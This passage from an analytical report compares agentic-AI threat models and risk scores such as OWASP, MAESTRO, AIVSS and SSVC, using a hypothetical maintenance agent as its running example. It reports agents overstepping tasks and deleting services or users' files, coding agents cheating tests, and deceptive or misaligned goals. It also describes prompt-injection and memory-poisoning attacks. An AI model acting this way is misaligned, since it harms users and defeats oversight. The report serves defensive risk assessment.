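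OWASP's central advice is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage it can then do. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, worries that security teams will respond by adding more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when it is generated anew on every run, and that agents with less freedom are less able to find and repair their own faults. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, much as reliability engineers do for large websites. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth replies, in effect, that permissions can be predictable even if the model is not. Hayes's argument is stronger for deletions, because quick detection helps little when there is no backup. But Maccherone's comparison is apt, since reliability engineers spend much of their time on failures that nobody intended.

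### MAESTRO and the agent's goals

The Cloud Security Alliance, another non-profit, published Huang's threat model, MAESTRO, in February 2025. Huang divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. the foundation model
2. data operations
3. the software framework for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
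7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users, businesses and one another

A team lists the threats in each layer, then looks for those that cross layers. For example, an attacker might break in through the infrastructure, poison the agent's stored data and so corrupt the next version of its model.

Huang rightly complains that older threat models miss, among other things, agents' unpredictable actions and the danger that their goals will drift from the intended purpose. But his example of a misaligned goal is a "corrupted" trading agent that maximises losses. In his model's seven layers, goals appear mainly in the ecosystem layer, under "agent goal manipulation", where an attacker changes them. Tool misuse in that layer also involves someone manipulating the agent. Misalignment appears again among the cross-layer threats, with poisoned data as the example of a cause.

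Only two of the thirteen threats in the ecosystem layer clearly need no attacker: agents that deny what they did, and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. A team that applied MAESTRO to the maintenance agent would therefore find many ways for an intruder to make it delete the booking service, but would have to add the case in which the agent deletes it with no intruder involved. Huang does recommend monitoring agents for unsafe behaviour while they run, which would help in both cases.

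A revised version, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), went out for open peer review in June. It has ten layers instead of seven, including some for governance, safety, monitoring and identity that cut across the rest. The Alliance now calls the problem "Agency Risk", but its summary still concentrates on "compromised" agents, which it compares to insider threats with legitimate credentials. The comparison would be more useful if it also covered agents that haven't been compromised, because employees also do a great deal of damage by mistake.

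### Government guidance on behaviour

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has a wider scope, covering risks that come from how agents behave as well as threats to agents and weaknesses in them. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it together and sorted the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

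None of these headings implies an attacker. An attacker can exploit an agent with too many permissions or a careless configuration, but such an agent can also do harm by accident. Accountability is a problem whenever nobody can establish who was responsible for a harmful action.

The agencies' description of agents helps to explain why behaviour needs its own group. They say agents differ from ordinary language-model systems partly because they pursue "underspecified objectives", and they give "minimize downtime for this server" as a sample goal. Even if nobody attacked it, the maintenance agent could achieve excellent downtime figures by renting ten spare servers and postponing every security update that requires a restart.

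The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. The maintenance agent does low-risk work according to its scores, but it has broad access. An organisation therefore needs a way to recognise a low-risk task before it can follow the advice.

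### Two research taxonomies

The threat model in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) does not require an attacker. The paper, by researchers at Australia's national science agency and the University of New South Wales, compares groups of agents to human societies and sorts their risks into four layers, the 4Cs. Core covers an agent's software, memory, tools and permissions. Connection covers how agents communicate and delegate. Cognition covers their beliefs, goals and plans, and Compliance covers laws, company rules and human oversight.

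The running example is a team of agents that responds to security alerts. An attacker could plant a false memory that an infected computer has already been isolated, which is a Core threat. But the team can also fail without an attacker. One agent might misread a log, and the others might repeat its summary until the mistake looks like a consensus (Connection). Or an agent rewarded for speed might close alerts without resolving them (Cognition). This is called reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies its measure of success instead of the purpose behind it.

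Abuadbba and his co-authors conclude that agents can fail "even when assets are secure". An agent can use only authorised tools and still do harm because its beliefs are wrong or its plan is bad. The maintenance agent's mistaken deletion was a failure of this kind. They propose that security research should protect "behavioral integrity", meaning that an agent's behaviour stays in line with what people intended. They give no way to measure this, and acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and still needs metrics and tests.

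The layers also overlap. The Replit deletion appears under Cognition, as a case of autonomy without effective limits, while a similar case from the same month appears under Compliance. In that case, Google's Gemini CLI coding assistant reportedly misinterpreted a failed attempt to create a folder and then removed a user's files. Two careful analysts could easily put the same deletion in different layers. The overlap matters little when a team is listing what might go wrong, but it would distort any attempt to count or compare risks.

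Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) link risk to five levels of autonomy in an earlier survey, *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*. A Level 1 agent follows fixed rules, like a question-and-answer bot, and they consider its security risk low. Level 2 adds limited memory and planning, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. At Level 3, the agent plans, acts and adjusts in a loop, so it can misuse tools or become unstable over a long task. Level 4 agents revise their own strategies and can reinforce their own errors. At Level 5, which they still consider an aspiration, an agent might appear to share human values while pursuing something else.

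The survey covers harm without an attacker, since most of its levels mix attacks with unprompted failures. It also looks more like a ranking than the other threat models do, because a higher level means more kinds of risk. But the levels describe how an agent thinks, and the harm depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. The company's old cleanup script would be at Level 1, with low risk, even though it could delete services. A maintenance agent that could only read tickets would be at the same level as one that could delete every server. The survey does compare external impact and control over resources, but only between broad types of AI system, not individual agents.

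Su and colleagues also disagree with OWASP about where safeguards belong. OWASP relies on limits outside the model. Su and colleagues argue that agents should not depend only on outside controls, and propose that an agent simulate the possible consequences of its plans and discard the unsafe ones. Such an agent might notice a harmful combination of permitted steps. But if it wrongly believes that a service is redundant, its simulation will probably contain the same error.

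### Keeping the three properties as the goal

*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore and the research organisation FAR.AI, stays closer to conventional security. It says that security must extend to agents' new features to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the underlying systems. On this view, planning, memory and tools are new ways to lose those properties. In the paper's main example, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's web page about setting up laptops. The company's HR chatbot reads the page and emails the payroll file to an outsider, which is a breach of confidentiality.

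The paper also includes misalignment as a source of harmful actions. An agent may misunderstand what its user wants, or it may have acquired unwanted goals through imperfect training, like coding agents that cheat to pass tests instead of doing the work. Such an agent's user gets bad software, although nobody has leaked, falsified or blocked anything in the usual sense. The causes in the paper are therefore broader than its stated goal, and a company could prepare for all of them while still looking only for damage to data and systems.

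However, there is a practical case for this approach. According to the paper, investigators may find it very hard to tell an agent's own behaviour from an intruder's, because the agent's reasoning is partly hidden. If the booking service disappears overnight, the company can record a loss of availability and start restoring the service before it knows the cause. But under the US agencies' definition, it cannot be sure that the deletion was a control incident until it has ruled out an attacker.

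The table compares the threat models by the kinds of harm they describe.

| Threat model | An attacker manipulates the agent | The agent makes a mistake | The agent pursues a goal its operator did not intend | Failures spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for agents | Yes, in most entries | Partly, under tool misuse and misplaced trust | Yes, under rogue agents | Yes, under cascading failures |
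| OWASP's excessive agency entry | Yes | Yes, including hallucination | Yes in principle, since the cause does not matter | Only through a malicious or compromised agent |
| MAESTRO (2025 version) | Yes, in most entries | In a few entries | Named as a gap, then mostly treated as manipulation | Yes, usually starting with an attack |
| Multinational guidance | Yes | Within its scope, as a risk from behaviour | Within its scope, as a risk from behaviour | Integrations and downstream use are within its scope |
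| 4C framework | Yes | Yes, under Cognition | Yes, under Cognition and Compliance | Yes, under Connection |
| Autonomy survey | Yes | Yes, including planning errors | Yes, especially at the higher levels | Mainly as exploitation of groups of agents |
| *Securing Agentic AI* | Yes, its main concern | Yes, as misunderstood instructions | Yes, as a result of imperfect training | Yes, mainly as spreading weaknesses and injected instructions |

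### Which of 200 agents to review first

An assessor who worked through these models would understand the maintenance agent much better than one who had only its three scores. The excessive agency entry would lead the assessor to ask who approves deletions, and the 4C framework would lead them to check whether the agent's measure of success rewards something the company doesn't want. Either step could lead to a useful change before anything went wrong.

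But if the company has 200 agents and a full threat model takes an analyst two days, covering all of them would take 400 working days, or nearly two years. The company needs to know which agents to review first, and it could only learn that from the threat models after finishing all the reviews.

Counting the threats that apply to each agent would be faster but misleading. A newsletter agent might read public web pages, remember earlier issues and exchange messages with several other agents, but only be able to save drafts for a human editor. Nearly all of OWASP's ten risks would apply to it in some form. Fewer apply to the maintenance agent, which reads internal tickets and rarely deals with other agents. A count would rank the newsletter agent higher, although a failure there would most likely result in a bad draft.

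MAESTRO includes a step in which the team rates each threat by likelihood and impact. This ranks the threats to a single system, but a company could extend it by comparing each agent's worst threat:

priority of an agent = max(likelihood × impact), for all threats to that agent

The result then depends mostly on the impact rating, for which Huang does not specify a scale. If the team uses the FIPS 199 levels and considers only the agent's own data, it will again rate the maintenance agent as low impact. Likelihood is just as hard to rate. For an attack, the team can consider who would want to break in and how hard that would be, but for an uninstructed action it needs to know the agent's propensity to act that way, which a list of threats does not include.

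*Securing Agentic AI* says that organisations struggle even to tell high-risk agents from low-risk ones, and it calls for step-by-step methods of sorting them into tiers. It also says there is no agreed measure of "agency risk", which would combine the likelihood of a harmful action with its "blast radius", or how much it could damage. OWASP is developing a numerical score, AIVSS, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues present their ten risks as part of a shared language that connects to it.

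## Does adding agent traits to a vulnerability score close the gap?

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale many security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to traits of the agent that contains the flaw, such as how freely it acts and how powerful its tools are.

Adding agent traits could account for the maintenance agent's freedom and tools, which had no effect on its three scores, but only if there is a vulnerability for the calculation to start from. The agent could delete the wrong service without having one.

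### How CVSS scores a flaw

The current rules are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams responding to security incidents. An analyst starts by describing how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, what permissions the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

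The analyst then gives the damage six ratings, each none, low or high. Three cover losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the "vulnerable system", which contains the flaw. The other three cover the same losses in "subsequent systems", which are any others affected as a result. If a flaw lets an intruder take over the maintenance agent, the agent is the vulnerable system and the booking service is a subsequent one. Since the intruder could use the agent to delete the booking service, the analyst would give high ratings to the losses of integrity and availability in subsequent systems. CVSS therefore captures some harm that the agent's asset classification misses.

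To turn these ratings into numbers, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups' severity, and fitted the resulting order to the 0-to-10 scale. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

A vulnerability assessment can record potential injuries to people in two ways. The software's supplier can add an optional "safety" label to a flaw that could cause at least one major injury, but this label never changes the score. An organisation that uses the software can also adjust the score for its own circumstances. If an attack would predictably injure someone, the organisation can set the integrity or availability rating for subsequent systems to "safety", a level above high, which affects the score.

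FIRST's definition of CVSS excludes financial losses, the number of customers affected and damage to reputation. If an intruder tricked the maintenance agent into buying twenty servers, the cost would not raise the score.

An organisation can also adjust the score by rating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the affected system, using definitions very close to those in FIPS 199. A company that reused the maintenance agent's three low ratings could lower the score of a serious flaw in the agent, and its engineers might then take longer to fix the flaw.

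### Ten traits and two formulas

Version 0.8 of AIVSS appears to be the latest. Huang (2026), who also wrote the MAESTRO threat model, announced it on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

OWASP explains the idea with SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in an ordinary input. Such a flaw might have a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. It could do much more damage in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor. OWASP calls the agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws.

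The assessor scores each of ten traits as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The table summarises OWASP's definitions of 0 and 1 and gives plausible scores for the maintenance agent.

| Trait | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts on live or critical systems without approval | 1: nobody approves its deletions |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad and powerful tools, such as control of cloud services | 1: it can delete cloud services |
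| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1: staff write tickets in plain language |
| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5: it reads only tickets and health logs |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies a great deal, with weak safeguards | 1: it may restart a service one day and delete it the next |
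| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its actions and reasons | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: its logs show every action but only some of its reasoning |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5: it remembers only the current session |
| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Takes on different roles as it works | 0: it has one account |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Belongs to a large or complex group of agents | 0.5: it takes some jobs from a planning agent |
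| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can alter its tools, or write and run code | 0: its configuration is fixed |

The maintenance agent's trait sum is 6.0 out of a possible 10. The assessor uses the sum to calculate an increase, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and then the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (trait sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

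The first bracket is the distance between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The traits determine how much of that distance is added to the CVSS score, so the result cannot go above 10. In an earlier version, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the agent score, according to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*. This meant a low agent score could lower the score of a severe flaw.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working method, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default. Attacks on agents are often ordinary sentences that anyone can copy, and attackers can use their own agents to turn a written description of a flaw into a working attack.

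The mitigation factor is 1.00 if safeguards are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and the organisation has shown that they work in realistic conditions. The default is 1.00.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over a series of conversations, until it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarm. The attack takes skill and does little damage, so the flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant's trait sum is 6.5, with one point each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a point for autonomy.

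AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw moves from low to high, and most of its final score comes from the assistant's traits.

The same method gives these results for two flaws in the maintenance agent, one minor and one severe, with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation:

minor flaw: 2.0 + (8.0 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 6.7

severe flaw: 9.0 + (1.0 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 9.6

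### When the traits outweigh the flaw

The two flaws started seven points apart and finished about three apart. To see why, let *s* be the trait sum divided by 10. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the two formulas combine into one:

AIVSS = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × 0.97*s* = 9.7*s* + CVSS × (1 − 0.97*s*)

The first term, 9.7*s*, depends only on the agent. The second contains the flaw, and its weight shrinks as the agent's traits increase.

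| Trait sum | Flaw with CVSS 2.0 | Flaw with CVSS 5.0 | Flaw with CVSS 9.0 | Change in AIVSS as CVSS goes from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |

For an agent with a trait sum of 9.0, going from the lowest CVSS score to the highest changes the result by less than 1.3 points. A minor flaw in that agent is rated critical, the same as a flaw that gives an intruder complete control.

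OWASP's own ten examples show the same compression. CVSS rates three of the flaws critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the AIVSS increase, seven are critical and three are high. High scores are expected here, because the examples illustrate OWASP's core risks in agents with many of the traits. But a security team deciding which of the ten flaws to fix first would learn less from AIVSS than from CVSS.

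OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals. The scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws, but the gaps between them have no fixed size. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may represent a different amount of harm from the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP advises assessors not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but to act on a difference that crosses a boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2. Under this advice, the seven critical flaws rank equally.

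A small difference in judgement can also move a score across a severity boundary. The minor flaw in the maintenance agent scores 6.7, which is medium. If a second assessor found the agent's logs less informative and gave opacity 1 instead of 0.5, the score would be 7.0, which is high.

Strong safeguards multiply the whole score by 0.67, so even the worst possible flaw in the most powerful agent scores only 6.7, which ranks as medium. With these safeguards, the severe flaw in the maintenance agent would drop from 9.6 to 6.4, below its CVSS score of 9.0, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

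When the increase is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises the organisation to constrain the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. The organisation could narrow what the agent may do alone, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. OWASP says that patching the flaw without doing any of this "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk".

This is sound advice for the maintenance agent, and more useful than the number. Like OWASP's principle of least agency, it protects against known and undiscovered flaws, and also against the agent's own mistakes. However, it is a poor fit for a score that rates a single flaw, because once engineers fix the flaw there is nothing left to score, even though the agent is as free to act as before.

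### Scoring an agent that has no flaw

OWASP tells assessors to calculate the increase "for each vulnerability". If testers find no vulnerability in the maintenance agent, it has no AIVSS score, even though it could still delete the booking service using permissions that work as the company intended.

OWASP's ten worked examples have the same limit, since none begins with an agent that is working normally and makes a bad decision. Eight begin with a hostile act, such as an injected instruction or a poisoned software library. The other two begin with a software defect. In one, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, and in the other, a group of agents fails to record its actions properly.

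OWASP does describe such a decision elsewhere in the same document. Under tool misuse, it gives a hypothetical agent with wide permissions that misreads an instruction to clear a cache of temporary files as an instruction to delete the root directory, which contains everything on the machine. OWASP blames the lack of a confirmation step or of limits on the damage. But in the example of tool misuse that OWASP scores, an attacker injects instructions.

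A defender of AIVSS could treat the missing confirmation step as the vulnerability, which would give the company something to score even if nobody attacked the agent. But the assessor would still need a CVSS score. The first CVSS questions are about where the attacker is and what access they need, so the assessor would have to invent an attacker, such as an intruder who requests a deletion through a false ticket.

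Imagining this attacker would give a fair idea of the size of the damage, since the booking service disappears either way. But the ease of the attack is a poor guide to the likelihood of an accident. If the company let only senior staff submit tickets, the attack would be harder and the CVSS score would fall, but the agent might be just as likely to misunderstand a genuine ticket.

The threat multiplier raises a similar problem. An accident is not an exploit, so a strict assessor would choose 0.50, the value for a flaw with no known exploit. With a CVSS score of 2.0, the maintenance agent would then score 4.4 instead of 6.7. The assessor might have to use the lower figure even after the agent had deleted the wrong service.

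OWASP recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before launch and again after major changes. This would give the company with 200 agents the kind of ranking it needs. The risk level determines how thoroughly the company tests an agent and who must approve its release. The committee bases the level on AIVSS scores and its own judgement, so it would rank an agent with no known flaws by judgement alone.

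The company could avoid this problem by entering a CVSS score of 0 for every agent, which leaves only the term 9.7*s*. The maintenance agent would score 5.8, and the company could compare its agents by their traits before anyone finds a flaw. OWASP doesn't propose this use, and how well it worked would depend on how well the ten traits indicate harm.

### What the traits count and what they omit

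All ten traits carry the same weight. A point for long-term memory counts as much as a point for powerful tools, although an agent can't delete a server with memory alone.

The newsletter agent can only save drafts for a human editor, but its trait sum would be 6.0, the same as the maintenance agent's. It would score 0 for autonomy, identity and self-modification, and 0.5 for tools and opacity. It would score 1 for language, context, non-determinism, persistence and multi-agent interaction, because it reads the public web, remembers earlier issues and exchanges messages with several other agents.

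OWASP's assistant scores 0 for tools because tool access plays no part in that example, yet its trait sum is half a point higher than the maintenance agent's. If the two had equally severe flaws, AIVSS would rank the assistant's flaw first.

Equal weights also give a company odd incentives. It could cut the maintenance agent's trait sum by a full point either by requiring an engineer to approve every action or by replacing plain-language tickets with structured forms. The forms would make some attacks harder but wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a service it had wrongly classified as redundant.

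Some traits count a danger that the CVSS score already includes. OWASP tells assessors to set the CVSS ratings for subsequent systems according to everything a compromised agent could reach through its tools and other agents. The traits for tools and multi-agent interaction then raise the score again for the same connections.

The traits do not include reversibility. CVSS has an optional "recovery" label for whether a system's services recover automatically, need a person to restore them or cannot be recovered, but the label never affects the score. An assessor might count a tested backup as a mitigation, since OWASP accepts safeguards that reduce a flaw's impact. Without that adjustment, a flaw that lets someone delete a database scores the same whether the company can restore the data in ten minutes or has lost it permanently.

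Propensity is missing too. Non-determinism comes closest, but it measures how much an agent's behaviour varies, and an agent can overstep its task consistently, for example by deleting every standby server it comes across. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed sharply in OpenAI's test of overstepping, but an assessor could reasonably give agents running on either model the same ten scores. OWASP tells organisations to reassess an agent when they introduce a new model, which is better than waiting up to three years, but the reassessment might not change the scores.

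AIVSS also makes little use of what CVSS offers on human safety. OWASP starts from the basic CVSS score, which excludes the adjustment an organisation could make for the risk of injury in its own circumstances. In another of OWASP's examples, malware on a laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. OWASP treats the shutdown as a loss of availability in the vulnerable system and records no effect on any subsequent system. The CVSS score is 6.9 (medium), and the agent traits raise it to 9.2. That seems about right for such a serious event, but no part of the calculation represents the people left without water.

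### The decision-tree version

OWASP is also working with outside partners on a companion to AIVSS that uses a decision tree instead of arithmetic. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes the tree, which uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that this method rates a flaw by its risk to a particular organisation instead of by technical severity.

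An SSVC tree ends in a decision about what to do. In CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, for example, the analyst answers five questions, including whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how it could affect public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions. The most urgent, "Act", means that the organisation should involve its leaders and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

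The tree for agents includes a rating of the agent itself, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, which has three levels. A copilot is an assistant that works under close human oversight and is not allowed to run code. A specialist has significant autonomy within one area and can use powerful tools. A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems, change its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure.

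CERT/CC advises organisations to rate the whole system periodically, for instance when they make a major update, rather than for every flaw. The maintenance agent could therefore have a level on its first day, before anyone had found a flaw in it.

The assessor can choose the level directly, but CERT/CC recommends working it out from three other ratings:

- **Execution power:** constrained, capable or high leverage, depending on how much the agent can do and how closely people supervise it.
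- **Environment and adaptation:** isolated, connected or pervasive, depending on how far outside signals, memory and other agents influence it.
- **Predictability and influence:** verifiable, uncertain or opaque, depending on how well people can anticipate and check its behaviour, and whether it might mislead them.

Each of these comes from its own smaller table. *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (ahouseholder, 2025) splits the design this way to keep it manageable. The final table has 27 rows, whereas a single table covering all twelve questions, with three possible answers each, would need 3¹² = 531,441.

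The predictability rating comes closer to measuring propensity than anything in the AIVSS formula. An agent counts as verifiable only if it rarely deviates from what people expect, which an assessor could judge from test results or past incidents. The reference to misleading people would also cover an agent like the one that invented online identities in AISI's test.

The maintenance agent probably has high leverage because it acts with little supervision. It is connected rather than pervasive, since it relies on a narrow set of signals and one account. Its partial logs make it uncertain. CERT/CC's table classifies an agent with these traits as a specialist, a label that describes it much better than three low scores do.

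But changes in what the agent may do often leave its level unchanged. If engineers had to approve its actions, its execution power might fall to capable, but it would still be a specialist. If the company took away all its permissions except reading tickets, its execution power would fall to constrained, but it would remain a specialist unless its behaviour also became verifiable. Of the 27 combinations, 16 give specialist, seven give prime mover and four give copilot.

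The table rates even an agent with constrained execution power as a prime mover if it is also pervasive and opaque. The newsletter agent could reach that level if nobody could follow its reasoning. It would then rank above the maintenance agent, even though it can't publish anything without an editor.

The level describes an agent's autonomy and influence. Elsewhere in the CERT/CC tree, the assessor rates how much damage a compromise would do. The highest rating covers severe financial loss and physical harm as well as data breaches, so it is broader than CVSS and could include a ruinous order for servers. But the rating applies only to a compromise, and the maintenance agent could place that order without being compromised.

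## Which dimensions are missing from an agent's classification?

A company that wants to rank 200 agents needs ratings that work for any agent, even those with no known flaws. CERT/CC's three levels are one attempt. Since November 2025, researchers, industry groups, a cloud provider and the government of Singapore have published others. These use two to twelve dimensions, with names that overlap but don't quite match.

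### Nine dimensions with no counterpart in the three scores

The most detailed classification is ARC, by Liu and colleagues, in which an assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Three of these concern data: how sensitive the data are, whether the agent could piece together something sensitive from harmless fragments, and how many routes data could take out of the system. A careful confidentiality score already covers most of what these three measure.

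The other nine dimensions have no counterpart in the confidentiality, integrity and availability scores. The table gives the ends of each scale and plausible scores for the maintenance agent.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight | 3: nobody approves its actions |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organisation | 2: it makes decisions about internal applications |
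| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2: a repair can take several dependent steps |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out full transactions | 3: it deletes services and buys capacity |
| System reach | One internal system | Third parties' systems or other domains | 3: it works on a rented cloud and emails suppliers |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole organisation or the public | 3: customers depend on the booking service |
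| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2: it remembers the current session |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3: it cannot take back an email |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1: it gives no orders to other agents |

An agent that scores low on confidentiality, integrity and availability therefore gets the top mark on five of the nine dimensions. But the dimensions are not independent. If the company moved the agent from one application to all of them, its decision scope, system reach and blast radius would probably all rise.

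Liu and colleagues' illustrative profiles also show how easily an assessor can overlook an agent's power to act. Their typical transaction agent makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for both action authority and reversibility. By the wording of the scale, an agent that executes payments should score 3 for action authority. The transaction agent's total is 15 out of 36, one point more than the total for a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents.

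### Twelve classes of action

A scheme for banks divides action authority much more finely. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description of each agent a bank uses, covering its autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the safeguards around it. The bank then claims that the agent works reliably within those limits, and a test can prove the claim wrong. The draft comes from a group at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

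They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard each one is to undo.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Search past transactions | Nothing to reverse |
| 2. Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to reverse |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Full |
| 5. Write internal records | Update a ticket | Reversible |
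| 6. Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partial |
| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
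| 12. Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies what the agent can do |

The classes are not strictly ordered by reversibility. A bank can unblock a card more easily than it can withdraw a message to a customer, and delegation comes last because of what it makes possible. The maintenance agent's work ranges from reading tickets (class 1) to deleting services (class 11).

On this scale alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking the two by autonomy would reverse the order. Their reasoning is sound within this scale, because reading changes nothing and a bank may never recover a wired payment.

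The comparison depends on two assumptions, however. One is that the read-only agent's data are not very sensitive. The twelve classes leave out data leaks, and Hsu and colleagues rate data access separately because they say it can raise a read-only agent's risk considerably. An agent that reads every customer's account without supervision could easily do more harm than one that prepares $50 transfers.

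The other assumption is that the click provides little protection. Drafting for a person is in class 3, which is fully reversible, so the assistant is dangerous only if the person approves the transfer without really checking it. Whether people check is a matter of oversight, which the class of action doesn't measure.

### Permission and autonomy

In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts agents into four "scopes" by their agency (what they may do) and autonomy (how independently they do it). Both rise together across the scopes, from none to limited, high and then full, even though AWS acknowledges that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

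Suppose one agent can delete every server the company rents and another can only add meetings to a calendar, and both need a person's approval for each action. Both belong in Scope 2. An agent that only reads, but decides for itself when and what to search, doesn't fit any scope well.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises the matrix for this and proposes a three-by-three grid. One side records whether the agent can read, write or do both, and the other records how independently it works. Huang then multiplies the two:

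risk score = operations (read 1, write 2, both 3) × independence (low 1, medium 2, high 3)

The criticism is right, but multiplying the two ratings undoes some of the benefit. In one of Huang's examples, an agent that looks for fraud on its own initiative but cannot block a payment scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for everything scores 2 × 1 = 2. The fraud agent gets the higher score, even though Huang describes it as inherently the less risky of the two.

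The grid also doesn't distinguish between types of write access. The newsletter agent saves drafts and the maintenance agent deletes servers, but both score 3 for operations because both can read and write. Permission and autonomy need separate ratings, and permission needs a scale closer to the twelve classes.

### Platforms, risk factors and IT tickets

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies platforms for building agents by their architecture, security, method of connecting tools, method of executing tasks, level of autonomy and place of deployment. This helps a company choose a platform, but two agents on the same platform can have the same six values even if one reads tickets and the other deletes servers.

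*ASTELD* is more useful here for how Li and colleagues chose its axes. They kept an axis only if they could observe it, it separated at least two systems, and no other axis already captured it. They also wanted to be able to add new platforms later. Their own results cast doubt on whether every axis meets the third condition, because across the eight platforms they compared, the architecture predicts the way of executing tasks. AutoGPT is a partial exception, since it was moving from one way to another.

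Other schemes list risk factors without a detailed scale:

- Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, consider autonomy, blast radius, how widely organisations use a given design, how mature the defences are, and the cost of fixing problems. They count harm without an attacker as a safety risk. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan an efficient day and it cancels a doctor's appointment.
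- Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses four dimensions: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its access permissions and the radius of its impact.
- *Recursive Governance* (2026) combines the greatest possible harm, on a scale of 1 to 10, with five levels of autonomy and a weighted count of the agent's tools.

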